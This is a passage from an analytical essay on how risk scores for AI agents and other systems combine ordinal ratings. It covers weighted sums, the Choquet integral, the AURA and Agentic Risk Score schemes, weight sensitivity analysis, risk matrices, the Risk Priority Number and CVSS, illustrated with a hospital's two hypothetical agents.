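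Multiplying ratings also requires a true zero, which adding them does not. Coding autonomy from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would lower every agent's sum by the same amount and preserve their order, but it could change the order of their products. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 2 has a larger product than an agent rated 4 on both (18 to 16). After the recoding, its product is smaller (9 to 12). Nobody has shown that the lowest autonomy level, approval of every action, should be coded 1 rather than 0.

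Marichal describes a more general remedy, the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to each single dimension and to every group of dimensions. Autonomy and difficulty of undoing harm can then have a larger weight together than the sum of their separate weights. The score starts at the system's lowest code and, for each level above it, adds the weight of the group of dimensions that reach that level.

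This can reproduce the hospital's judgements about the four versions of X. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for autonomy alone, 0.3 for reach alone and 0.35 for the two together, and that adding difficulty raises these weights to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The archiving versions then score 1.45 in one department and 1.6 in the whole hospital, while the deleting versions score 2.7 and 2.2. However, four dimensions need 14 such weights, and ten need 1,022. The method accounts for interaction between dimensions, but it assumes interval scales that are comparable across them, so it does not justify the codes.

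Changing the dimensions may be simpler. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many specialists blame failures of independence on badly chosen dimensions. The hospital could replace autonomy and difficulty with a single rating for the danger of unnoticed, permanent damage. Both archiving versions would be low, approved deletion medium and unwatched deletion high. If this rating has a weight of 1.5 and reach has a weight of 1, the weighted sum gives the order the hospital wants in both rows. Someone still has to judge how approval and reversibility combine, but readers can see that judgment in the wording of the rubric.

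### Does a measure of spread repair the average?

AURA, the scheme by Satta Chiris and Mishra, relies on a weighted sum but adds a warning about uneven ratings. A language model, with human help where needed, scores an action from 0 to 1 on each dimension in each relevant context. If u is the weight of a dimension, p the weight of a context within it and s the score, then

γ = sum over dimensions of u × (sum over contexts of p × s).

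Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a result from 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra defend the linear formula because its result never falls when a score rises and because it permits sparse weights. Many other rules, including the maximum, also never fall when a score rises, so this property does not show that the dimensions are independent.

AURA also calculates the weighted variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean. An optional "concentration coefficient" is 200 times the square root of the variance and runs from 0 to 100. A low total with a high variance means one or two scores account for most of the risk. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of those outliers.

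Measuring concentration can catch cases that the mean misses. If an action scores 1 on one of ten equally weighted dimensions and 0 on the rest, its total is 10 but its concentration is 60. It would get automatic approval under the sample thresholds, which depend on the total alone, but would need a review under the advice on variance. An organisation that uses both has to decide which takes priority.

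The variance doesn't reveal whether the outlier is good or bad. Take two actions, each with four equally weighted scores:

- The first has 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3.
- The second has 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

Both have a total of 45 and a concentration of about 52, but one has a severe problem on a single dimension and the other has moderate problems on three. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at the separate scores, which AURA can also display as charts.

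In AURA's worked example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form with personal data. The total is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the variance is 0.07. The scores for consent, autonomy and reversibility are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55. AURA makes the agent pause, confirm which email address to use and verify the user's identity. That remedy fits the high score for consent and could not be inferred from the total and variance alone.

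The measure doesn't determine whether X or Y ranks higher either. With low, medium and high coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, X has a total of 62.5 and a concentration of about 83, while Y has 75 and 50. X's risk is more concentrated, but AURA has no rule for ranking it higher on that basis. The hospital could add a multiple of the concentration to the total, and X would then rank above Y if the multiple were above about 0.38.

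Such a rule would sometimes raise a system's risk score when the system became safer. A system rated high on all four dimensions has a total of 100 and a concentration of 0. If engineers lower one rating from high to low, the total falls to 75, but the concentration rises to about 87. With a multiple of 0.38, the combined score rises from 100 to about 108, although the system is safer on one dimension and no worse on the others. Any multiple large enough to put X ahead of Y has this defect. AURA's variance is therefore more useful for deciding when a person should look at the separate ratings than for correcting the ranking.

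### Replacing levels with values or estimates

An organisation that still wants to add codes could obtain them through interviews, as in the example with patients and hours. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that analysts seldom use the full procedure. The procedure needs dimensions that vary almost continuously, and people find it hard to judge when two imaginary systems are equally bad. An error in an early answer affects many later codes, and experiments have found several biases in people's answers. Analysts often use shortcuts, such as asking directly for the point halfway between two levels, but these have a weaker theoretical basis.

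A hospital comparing only a few systems can trade off dimensions without assigning any codes. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this method, called even swaps, with a consultant choosing between five offices. The consultant decides that having 8 percentage points more of the clients nearby would make up for five more minutes of commuting. Changing one office in both respects gives an imaginary office that is just as good and has the same commuting time as the other remaining offices, so the consultant can ignore commuting when comparing them. After a few more swaps, one office is clearly the best. The hospital's earlier judgements about X and Y, which weighed irreversibility against changing rules and supervision against reach, were trade-offs of this kind. However, the hospital would have to answer new trade-off questions for each new system.

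Values obtained in these ways describe what people consider bad. To rank systems by expected harm, the hospital would have to replace the levels with estimates of probabilities and losses. In probabilistic risk assessment, long used for nuclear power plants and spacecraft, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how damaging each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities could lead to harm in society, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions.

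Estimates of this kind show where interactions come from. Suppose each clean-up by a version of X costs one hour of work in every department it covers. Unwatched deletion also causes permanent losses that the hospital values at 20 hours per department, and approval prevents nine tenths of them. If the hospital has five departments, the expected costs are:

- archiving, unwatched, one department: 1 hour
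- archiving, approved, whole hospital: 5 × 1 = 5 hours
- deleting, unwatched, one department: 1 + 20 = 21 hours
- deleting, approved, whole hospital: 5 × (1 + 2) = 15 hours

These costs put the versions in the order that no weighted sum of the ratings could reproduce. Approval doesn't change the cost of the archiving versions because archiving causes no permanent loss for it to prevent. The calculation multiplies where one event depends on another and adds where harms accumulate. Both operations are meaningful because the numbers have units.

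By the same reasoning, the plain mean of 1, 2 and 3 would rank systems by expected harm if each step on every dimension multiplied that harm by ten, whatever the other ratings were. The hospital's rubric does not support this assumption. For instance, "fully reversible" might remove permanent losses altogether instead of dividing them by ten.

The main objection is that the estimates may be little more than guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to assess than most engineered systems. An analyst can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers, but a neural network does not divide neatly into such parts. There is also little history of failures, tests reveal only some of the possible risks, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.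 That description fits Y, which rewrites its instructions every night.

Broad bands may also fail to separate two systems. Suppose staff estimate that X will destroy 1 to 10 scans a year that someone later needs, and that 1 to 10 per cent of these losses will harm a patient. They estimate that Y will mislead 10 to 100 patients a year, and that 0.1 to 1 per cent of them will come to harm. Each system would then harm between 0.01 and 1 patient a year, so the hospital cannot rank them on this evidence.

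This also takes a lot of work. Someone has to figure out how each agent could do harm, find evidence for every estimate and start again when the agent changes. But the staff can then see which estimate matters most and try to improve it, for example by checking how often doctors ask for scans old enough for X to delete. If X destroys 50 needed scans in its first year, the hospital will know that its estimate was wrong. A rating of 3 for difficulty of undoing harm doesn't correspond to any number of lost scans, so the same losses could not show that the rating was wrong.

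## Weights and how far the ranking depends on them

An organisation without good estimates of harm will probably keep adding codes, and its members will then argue about the weights. Equal weights put Y ahead of X, by 2.5 to 2.25. Suppose the hospital instead gives autonomy a weight of 0.4, difficulty of undoing harm 0.3, reach 0.2 and freedom of the rules to change 0.1:

- X: 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.6
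- Y: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3

X now ranks higher, although nobody has changed a rating.

### What a weight means

With these weights, one step on the autonomy scale adds as much to the score as two steps on the reach scale. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of indices that rank countries and universities, describes the ratio of two weights as the rate at which one variable substitutes for the other. That rate depends on the units of each scale, so the weights don't show that autonomy is twice as important as reach.

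Suppose the hospital adopts a five-level autonomy scale. Level 1 still means that a person approves every action, and the top level, now 5, still means that nobody watches. An agent that acts while a person can step in gets a 3. X's autonomy code rises from 3 to 5 and Y's from 2 to 3, so with equal weights both systems average 2.75. Autonomy still has a weight of one quarter, but going from the best level to the worst now adds a full point to the average instead of half a point. Halving autonomy's weight relative to the others would restore the old ranking.

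Liu and colleagues also use a five-level autonomy scale, but they convert it to low (levels 1 and 2), medium (3 and 4) or high (5) and keep it out of their average. The average also leaves out any dimension that does not apply to an agent, so if only eight of the twelve apply, each gets a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/12. This is the same as giving every missing dimension the average of the ones that apply. An agent with four highs and four lows then scores 2. If the other four dimensions don't apply because the agent cannot cause that kind of harm, "low" might be a fairer rating for them, and the score would be 1.67.

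Index builders often choose weights by giving each expert 100 tokens to divide among the variables according to their importance, without mentioning the range of the scales. Swing weighting takes that range into account. Staff imagine an agent rated low on everything and decide which single change from low to high would be worst. They give that change, or swing, 100 points and score the other swings against it. If they give autonomy 100 points, difficulty of undoing harm 75, reach 50 and changing rules 25, dividing by the total of 250 produces weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the five-level autonomy scale, they would first divide each dimension's points by the length of its scale, which is 4 for autonomy and 2 for the rest.

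Staff should give different answers if the rubric changes. If "high" reach meant every hospital in the country instead of one hospital and its public, they should give the swing in reach more than 50 points, even if they cared about reach no more than before. Swing weighting compares only the ends of the scales, so someone still has to justify placing medium halfway between them. It also gives each dimension one fixed weight, which fails if dimensions interact, as autonomy and reversibility may.

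### A score with open weights

The Agentic Risk Score that Aldridge and Krawciw propose for finance has the same form as the hospital's sum:

score = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × reversibility + w₃ × blast radius + w₄ × policy mutability

Each rating runs from 1 to 3, and the weights must add up to 1. The hospital's term for "blast radius" is "reach". Only Y reaches the 2.5 threshold for mandatory controls with equal weights, but only X does with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each institution chooses its own weights, so the hospital would be following the scheme either way.

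On the reversibility scale, a higher score means more risk, so harm that nobody can undo should get a 3. Some of the published ratings go the other way. For an agent that approves or declines payments, Aldridge and Krawciw write that the harm to a wrongly declined customer cannot be undone, but they rate reversibility 1. They do the same for Air Canada's chatbot, which told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. Yet they rate "impaired" reversibility 2 to 3 for a hedge fund and 1 to 2 for customer-service agents.

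The direction of the reversibility scale can decide whether controls are mandatory. The payments agent is rated 3 for autonomy and 2 to 3 for both blast radius and mutability. With equal weights and a 1 for reversibility, it scores between 2.0 and 2.5 and reaches the threshold only if both uncertain ratings are at their highest. With a 3 for reversibility, it scores between 2.5 and 3.0 and always reaches the threshold. X's score would also fall if an assessor gave its permanent deletions a 1, from 2.25 to 1.75 with equal weights and from 2.6 to 2.0 with the other weights.

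The hedge fund Situational Awareness shows how the choice of weights can hide a large risk. People ran the fund, not an AI agent, but Aldridge and Krawciw rate it for comparison. In July 2026 it had to sell its public shares at a discount, and its reported assets fell from about $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks. They give it 1 for autonomy, 1 for mutability and 3 for blast radius, and point out that a score based only on autonomy and mutability would have made it look safe. But even if it gets a 3 for reversibility, equal weights on all four dimensions give it only 2.0. To reach 2.5, reversibility and blast radius would together need at least three quarters of the weight.

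Aldridge and Krawciw also rate a strategy that trades shares on a language model's reading of the news. They say it needs mandatory controls under any weighting that gives "material weight" to blast radius or to dependence on vendors. The formula does not support this claim, and dependence on vendors is not one of its four dimensions. With the highest ratings in the published ranges, the strategy gets a 3 for blast radius and 2 for everything else. Its score is therefore 2 + w₃, which reaches the 2.5 threshold for mandatory controls only if blast radius gets at least half the weight. If the strategy placed its own trades, its autonomy rating would rise to 3, and equal weights would then put it at exactly 2.5. Aldridge and Krawciw call the score a triage instrument, not a validated measure of risk.

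### Which weights put X ahead

Before debating weights, the hospital can check whether they matter for a given pair of systems. If one system is at least as bad as the other on every dimension and worse on at least one, it ranks as riskier under any positive weights. Otherwise, as with X and Y, the order depends on the weights chosen.

For such a pair, subtracting one score from the other shows what the order depends on. X is one level worse on autonomy and on difficulty of undoing harm, while Y is one level worse on reach and two on changing rules. X therefore leads when

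w₁ + w₂ > w₃ + 2 × w₄.

With equal weights, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.75. Moving slightly more than 8 percentage points from the weight on changing rules to the weight on autonomy puts X ahead, and few committees could justify their weights that precisely.

The hospital can also ask how many of all possible weightings favour each system. Suppose every set of four weights that add up to 1 is equally likely. One way to draw such weights is to take four independent numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divide each by their total. Let T be the third number plus twice the fourth. The first two numbers add up to more than T with probability

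E[e^(−T)] + E[T × e^(−T)] = 1/6 + 7/36 = 13/36.

X ranks higher for about 36 per cent of weightings and Y for 64 per cent. Y alone reaches the threshold of 2.5 for half of all weightings, X alone for about 28 per cent and neither for about 22 per cent. Both reach it only in borderline cases.

The 36 per cent is the share of weightings for which X leads, not the probability that X is riskier. This share depends on the units, and would be exactly half with the five-level autonomy scale. It also counts every weighting equally, which no longer makes sense once staff know anything about their priorities. If they agree only that autonomy deserves at least as much weight as difficulty of undoing harm, difficulty at least as much as reach, and reach at least as much as changing rules, X leads for about 98 per cent of the remaining weightings. If they agree on the opposite order, Y leads for all of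 them.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis extends this calculation to any number of systems. As Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) explain in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, a computer draws a set of weights at random from those the organisation considers possible, ranks all the systems and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which a system takes a given place is its *rank acceptability index* for that place. The average of the weights that put a system first is its *central weight vector*, which describes the priorities of someone who would rank it there. For X and Y, with all weightings equally likely, the results are:

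| | Ranks as riskier | Autonomy | Difficulty of undoing harm | Reach | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36% of weightings | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Y | 64% of weightings | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A board could find these weights easier to discuss than the scores. It can ask whether its priorities are closer to the first row or the second.

*Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method* (2020) applies the analysis to plans for reusing a historic building and gives the usual reason for using it. When several sets of weights fit what the decision-maker has said, a recommendation based on only one of them is somewhat arbitrary. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies the analysis to rankings of countries by AI development, and also counts how often each country ranks above each of the others. *Stochastic Multiobjective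 Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists another version, which is meant for ordinal ratings. The hospital could likewise draw the codes for medium at random along with the weights, so that the results reflect its doubts about both.

### Weight and influence

How much each dimension affects a ranking depends on the variances and correlations of the scores, as well as on the weights. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, all with equal weight. If the scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the average and teaching for only 11 per cent. Even if all three have the same variance, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration means that teaching explains nearly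 three times as much of the variation in the average as publications do.

Paruolo and colleagues measured each variable's influence in six published indices by estimating how much the index's variance would fall, on average, if that variable were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 per cent for school enrolment to 33 per cent each for life expectancy and income. But fixing any one of the four variables would have cut the variance by roughly 80 per cent, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on all. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of variables had equal weights, but fixing one would have cut the variance by about two thirds and fixing the other by less than a tenth. The groups in that index are to some extent negatively correlated. For four of the six indices,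 no set of positive weights would have produced the relative influence that the published weights implied.

The same would happen with agents. Suppose that nine in ten of a company's agents are rated high for autonomy and the rest medium, while half are rated low for reach and half high. If the two ratings are unrelated and have equal weights, reach accounts for about eleven times as much of the variation in scores as autonomy does. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because autonomy can't do much to separate agents that are nearly all alike in it, and the rate at which autonomy should offset reach between two agents doesn't depend on the company's other agents. But it is a mistake to tell the board that autonomy and reach contribute equally to the ranking.

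### When equal weights are good enough

The standard defence of equal weights comes from Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Earlier research had shown that statistical formulas with fitted weights predict outcomes such as graduate students' grades better than experts' intuition does. Dawes argued that formulas with cruder weights, including equal ones, also predict better than intuition. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, a formula that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples, and later small studies had similar results.

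A formula with equal weights will probably predict new cases about as well as a regression if its predictors have some validity and are on comparable scales, according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013). This is because a regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample that don't recur in new cases.

This defence requires an outcome to check against. Researchers could ask the couples whether they were happy and look up the students' grades, so they knew that the predictors had some validity and that equal weights did little damage. The hospital has no comparable record of harm for X and Y, so it doesn't know whether its four dimensions predict harm at all.

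Correlation between the predictors also matters. The table compares scores that use equal weights with scores that use weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, assuming four dimensions with equal variances and the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between each pair of dimensions | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.91 |
| −0.2 | 0.79 |

When a bad rating on one factor tends to come with bad ratings on the others, the choice of weights makes little difference to the overall ranking. But a sensible organisation may produce the opposite pattern by letting agents act alone only where people can undo their mistakes, and requiring approval elsewhere. The more consistently it does this, the more its ranking depends on the weights. Even if the rankings from two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.98, some close pairs, like X and Y, would be in a different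 order.

### Two claims of robustness

Some designers of AI risk scores do test their weights. One such score covers "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and the Skill Agentic Risk Score is

(2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × blast radius + 2 × chaining) / 2.7,

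which runs from 0 to 10. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) justifies the lower weights on the ground that sensitive data and irreversible actions make an attack worse but do not provide a way in. *SkillVetBench* (2026) uses the same weights but gives a different reason, which is that these two dimensions overlap with conventional severity scores. It describes the weights as "a design choice, not a fitted parameter".

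*SkillVetBench* compares its results with those from equal weights. One figure moved by less than 1 per cent, to 6.59, and one skill scored 8.0 either way. Small shifts are to be expected when the weights are 2 and 1.5, but they don't show that verdicts stay the same. For example, a skill with 3 for both data sensitivity and irreversibility and 0 for everything else moves from 3.3 ("benign") to 4.0 ("suspicious") under equal weights. A better test would report how many skills change category or rank.

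Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, make a stronger claim about severity levels. They ranked nine categories of harm using 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. Severity here belongs to the group harmed and not to the incident. In their illustrative order, artists and content creators are at level 1, workers at 5, vulnerable groups at 7 and the general public at 9, so an annoyance to the public counts for more than a worker's death. With nine groups, their formula amounts to

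(mean level − 0.5) / 9.

Political and economic harm came first, at 0.85, and financial and business harm last, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues stress that only the order of the groups matters, not the numbers. But the formula replaces any numbers with 1 to 9, so it still averages equally spaced codes.

The ranking was tested by swapping randomly chosen neighbouring levels once, twice or five times. The single swap was run in 20 random versions, and the others had a similar set-up. The rankings of the harm categories hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This could mean that the ranking is robust, or that severity has little influence on it.

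Their other results show that severity can change the scores considerably. When they let the groups take any order, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, and even the category that varied least, financial and business harm, ranged from 0.35 to 0.67. Under the formula, reversing the whole order changes each score to 1 minus its original value. Political and economic harm would then drop from first place to last, at 0.15, and financial and business harm would rise from last to first, at 0.49.

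The ranking is therefore stable only under small changes to the order. Fully reversing the order of nine levels takes 36 swaps of neighbours, but the test made at most five. Each swap moves a category's score by one ninth of the difference between the two groups' shares of its harm. If one group suffers 40 per cent of the harm in a category and the next group in the order suffers 10 per cent, swapping them moves the score by about 0.03.

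Random swaps are also a poor model of how people disagree. Someone who thinks harm to vulnerable groups is the worst kind would move those groups from level 7 to level 9, which takes two swaps. Two successive random swaps would produce that order only about once in 64 tries. The new order would raise the score for physical harm, which falls most often on vulnerable groups, and lower the score for political and economic harm, which falls mostly on the groups now at the top. Vei and colleagues suggest that affected people could help set the order. Asking several of them separately, and publishing the resulting rankings, would test the ranking against disagreements people really have.

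## Do scored rankings track real harm? Evidence from older fields

Asking affected people to rank the systems themselves would show how much a ranking depends on priorities, but not whether the systems near the top do more harm. A score that tracks harm has *criterion validity*, which is agreement with an outcome recorded independently of the score. One way to measure it is to take every pair of systems that did different amounts of harm and calculate the share in which the more harmful system had the higher score. That share is 100% for a perfect score and 50% on average for random guessing.

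Criterion validity differs from meaningfulness and from agreement between raters. Suppose the hospital ranked its agents by the number of letters in their names. Letter counts form a ratio scale, so the ranking would stay the same under every change the scale allows, and any two people would get the same counts, but the length of an agent's name is unrelated to the harm it does to patients. A score can also fail the recoding test and still track harm. Disagreement between raters does limit criterion validity, because when two assessors rank the same pair in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong.

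Agents have too short a history to settle the matter, but safety managers, engineers and security teams have used similar scores for decades.

### What a risk matrix can order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had made matrices popular, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

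Some risk matrices score risks by averaging ratings. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces one from the US Army with five levels of likelihood and four of consequence. Wall describes its cells as products, but their values are weighted averages, with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence. An almost certain but negligible event scores 2.6, and so does an unlikely but serious one.

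Cox compared a matrix's ranking of risks with their ranking by frequency times severity. The matrix does worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and each scale has two levels, with "high" starting at 0.5. Two low ratings make a low risk, and one low and one high make a medium risk.

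| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.60 (high) | 0.15 (low) | Medium | 0.090 |

B is the largest risk but gets the lowest priority. The same reversal occurs all along the line. A hazard with two low ratings has a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, so its probability times its severity is at least 0.125, while every hazard with one high rating has a smaller product. The matrix therefore misorders every pair of hazards to which it gives different priorities, and ranking them at random would be more accurate. Averaging the ratings makes the same mistakes. If low is coded as 1 and high as 2, hazards with two low ratings average 1 and those with one high rating average 1.5.

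Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common because managers work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. A hospital would create a similar pattern if it let agents act alone only where staff can undo mistakes.

Cox also worked out what a consistent matrix requires, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. At the least, every risk in the red cells should be larger than every risk in the green ones. A small increase in both likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red. Equal risks should also have the same colour, at least at the extremes. With three levels each for likelihood and severity, the only scheme that meets these conditions colours a cell green if either rating is low, red if both are high, and yellow otherwise.

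Even this scheme can't rank every pair of hazards correctly. Hazards of equal risk lie on a curve, because a lower likelihood offsets a higher severity, but cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the curve passes through cells of different colours. If each scale runs from 0 to 1 and has three equal levels, the product of likelihood and severity ranges from 0 to 0.33 in green cells, 0.11 to 0.67 in yellow and 0.44 to 1 in red. A green risk can therefore be three times as large as a yellow one. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

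An average of the codes 1, 2 and 3 can't reproduce Cox's scheme. A low and a high rating average 2, and so do two mediums, but the scheme colors the low-high combination green and the two mediums yellow. Multiplying the codes does separate them, giving 3 and 4. If the hazards in the example above lie evenly along the line, Cox's three-level scheme correctly orders every pair it separates, whereas the average gets two thirds of the pairs it separates wrong.

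Adding codes makes more sense when each level stands for a fixed multiple of the one below. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 adds ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes all three scales as logarithmic. The levels in the hospital's rubric are not spaced this way.

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, from choosing the factors to acting on the result. Many concern vague levels. ISO 26262's examples place situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" one level below those that an average driver meets at least once a month, and a situation that comes up every six weeks could go in either. Other problems concern inverted rankings. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car gets 2 for size and 3 for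 frequency, and the plane gets 4 and 1, so multiplying the ratings gives the car 6 and the plane 4. Krisper puts the car's yearly leak at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, against 200 for the plane. The plane therefore gets the lower score even though it leaks nearly eight times as much. Averaging the ratings instead gives both 2.5.

Krisper adds that such errors can persist because years may pass between an assessment and the event it concerns, and by then the assessors have often left. This delay affects numerical forecasts too, but it is at least clear what result would prove a forecast of 26 litres wrong.

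### The case for matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased or have an agenda. On this view, much of the problem comes from bad design and bad use. The three-level calculation partly supports this view, since a better colouring removed every error the two-level matrix made, but better colouring doesn't help someone who averages the codes.

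Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, with frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. More severe infections tended to be rarer (rank correlation −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's worst case were present, but the matrix still ordered its categories correctly. Epstein-Barr virus, a medium risk, had a frequency-severity product of 90, while the largest product among the low risks was 3. The researchers found an inversion only after generating extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

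This is weaker support than it seems. The low category covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. The frequencies came from health records, but the researchers assigned a power of ten to each severity level, so the study was partly comparing the matrix with another set of assigned scores. For example, HIV was given 1,000 times the severity of cytomegalovirus, with no evidence from the transfusion records for that ratio. Cytomegalovirus still came out as the far larger risk because it was 400,000 times as common among donors.

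Another defence of matrices is that organisations use them because they lack data. Wall replies that the experts who would fill in the matrix could help to build a model instead. In an earthquake example, geologists estimate how often earthquakes occur and how strong they are, and engineers and insurers estimate the damage at each strength. A simulation then produces a range of costs, and the decision-maker judges whether that range is acceptable. This works because earthquakes have a long record and buildings fail in familiar ways, which is less true of an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

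Matrices may also help people discuss risks, whatever their value for ranking, but the evidence is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix was not always better than text. Labels that reflected the uneven spacing of the levels helped people understand the matrix.

### The Risk Priority Number

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a product can fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often its cause occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in time. They then multiply the three ratings to get the Risk Priority Number. The cube root of this number is the geometric mean of the ratings, so ranking failures by Risk Priority Number is a form of averaging.

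Suppose a burst brake line is rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and rattling trim is rated 3, 10 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives both failures a Risk Priority Number of 120, as it does for 22 of the other 998 possible combinations.

The product of the three ratings, each from 1 to 10, ranges from 1 to 1,000 but takes only 120 different values. Readers can check this count by grouping the products by how many of the ratings are 7. No product falls into two groups, because 7 is the only rating that is a multiple of 7.

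| Ratings equal to 7 | Different products |
|---|---|
| None | 78 |
| One | 32 |
| Two | 9 |
| Three | 1 |

If two ratings are sevens, the product is 49 times one of the nine other ratings. If one rating is a seven, the product is 7 times the product of two other ratings, which can take 32 values. Of the 78 products without a seven, 37 have no factor of five, 24 have one, 13 have two and 4 have three.

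The possible scores are also unevenly spaced. Every whole number from 1 to 10 occurs, but nothing lies between 900 and 1,000. Lowering one rating from 10 to 9 reduces the score by 100 points when the other two ratings are 10, but by one point when they are both 1. A target such as "reduce the number by 50" can therefore require very different amounts of work, depending on the starting ratings.

Krisper correctly objects that easier detection can greatly reduce the number without making the hazard any less severe. Detection does reduce expected harm if someone acts on it, but how much the number falls is not tied to how much harm detection prevents.

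Unlike averages, products can also change the ranking of risks depending on whether the highest or lowest rating means worst. Both kinds of scale are in use. A critique of the oil industry's risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that some give worse risks higher scores and others give them lower scores. Suppose two hazards are rated (5, 1) and (3, 2) on five-level scales where 5 is worst. Their products are 5 and 6, so the second ranks as worse. If 1 is worst instead, the ratings become (1, 5) and (3, 4), the products are 5 and 12, and the first ranks as worse. Averaging ranks the first hazard as worse in both cases.

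In 2019 two car-industry associations, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, dropped the Risk Priority Number from their joint handbook because it gives severity, occurrence and detection equal weight, so very different failures can have similar numbers. They replaced it with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority for action to each combination of ratings. Severity counts most in the table, followed by occurrence and then detection, so a burst brake line no longer has to share a priority with a rattle. The objection concerns how the old number traded the three ratings against each other, and it would apply even if the number had predicted failures fairly well.

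### How CVSS produces a score

Software security has a public list of what attackers went on to do, which the other fields mostly lack. Its standard measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the organisation FIRST maintains. In version 3.1, an analyst chooses a level for each of eight features of a flaw. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, Scope, records whether the attack can reach beyond the vulnerable component.

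Each level has a code. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. When Scope is unchanged, they are:

exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × user

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10. Some flaws let anyone on the internet take complete control of a system, with no special conditions, account or help from a user. Such a flaw has attack codes of 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and a code of 0.56 for each kind of loss. Its exploitability is then 3.89 and its impact 5.87, which gives a score of 9.8, or Critical. If a user has to click on something, the last attack code falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, or High.

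Those codes need justification as much as the hospital's do. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier critics who found that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified".

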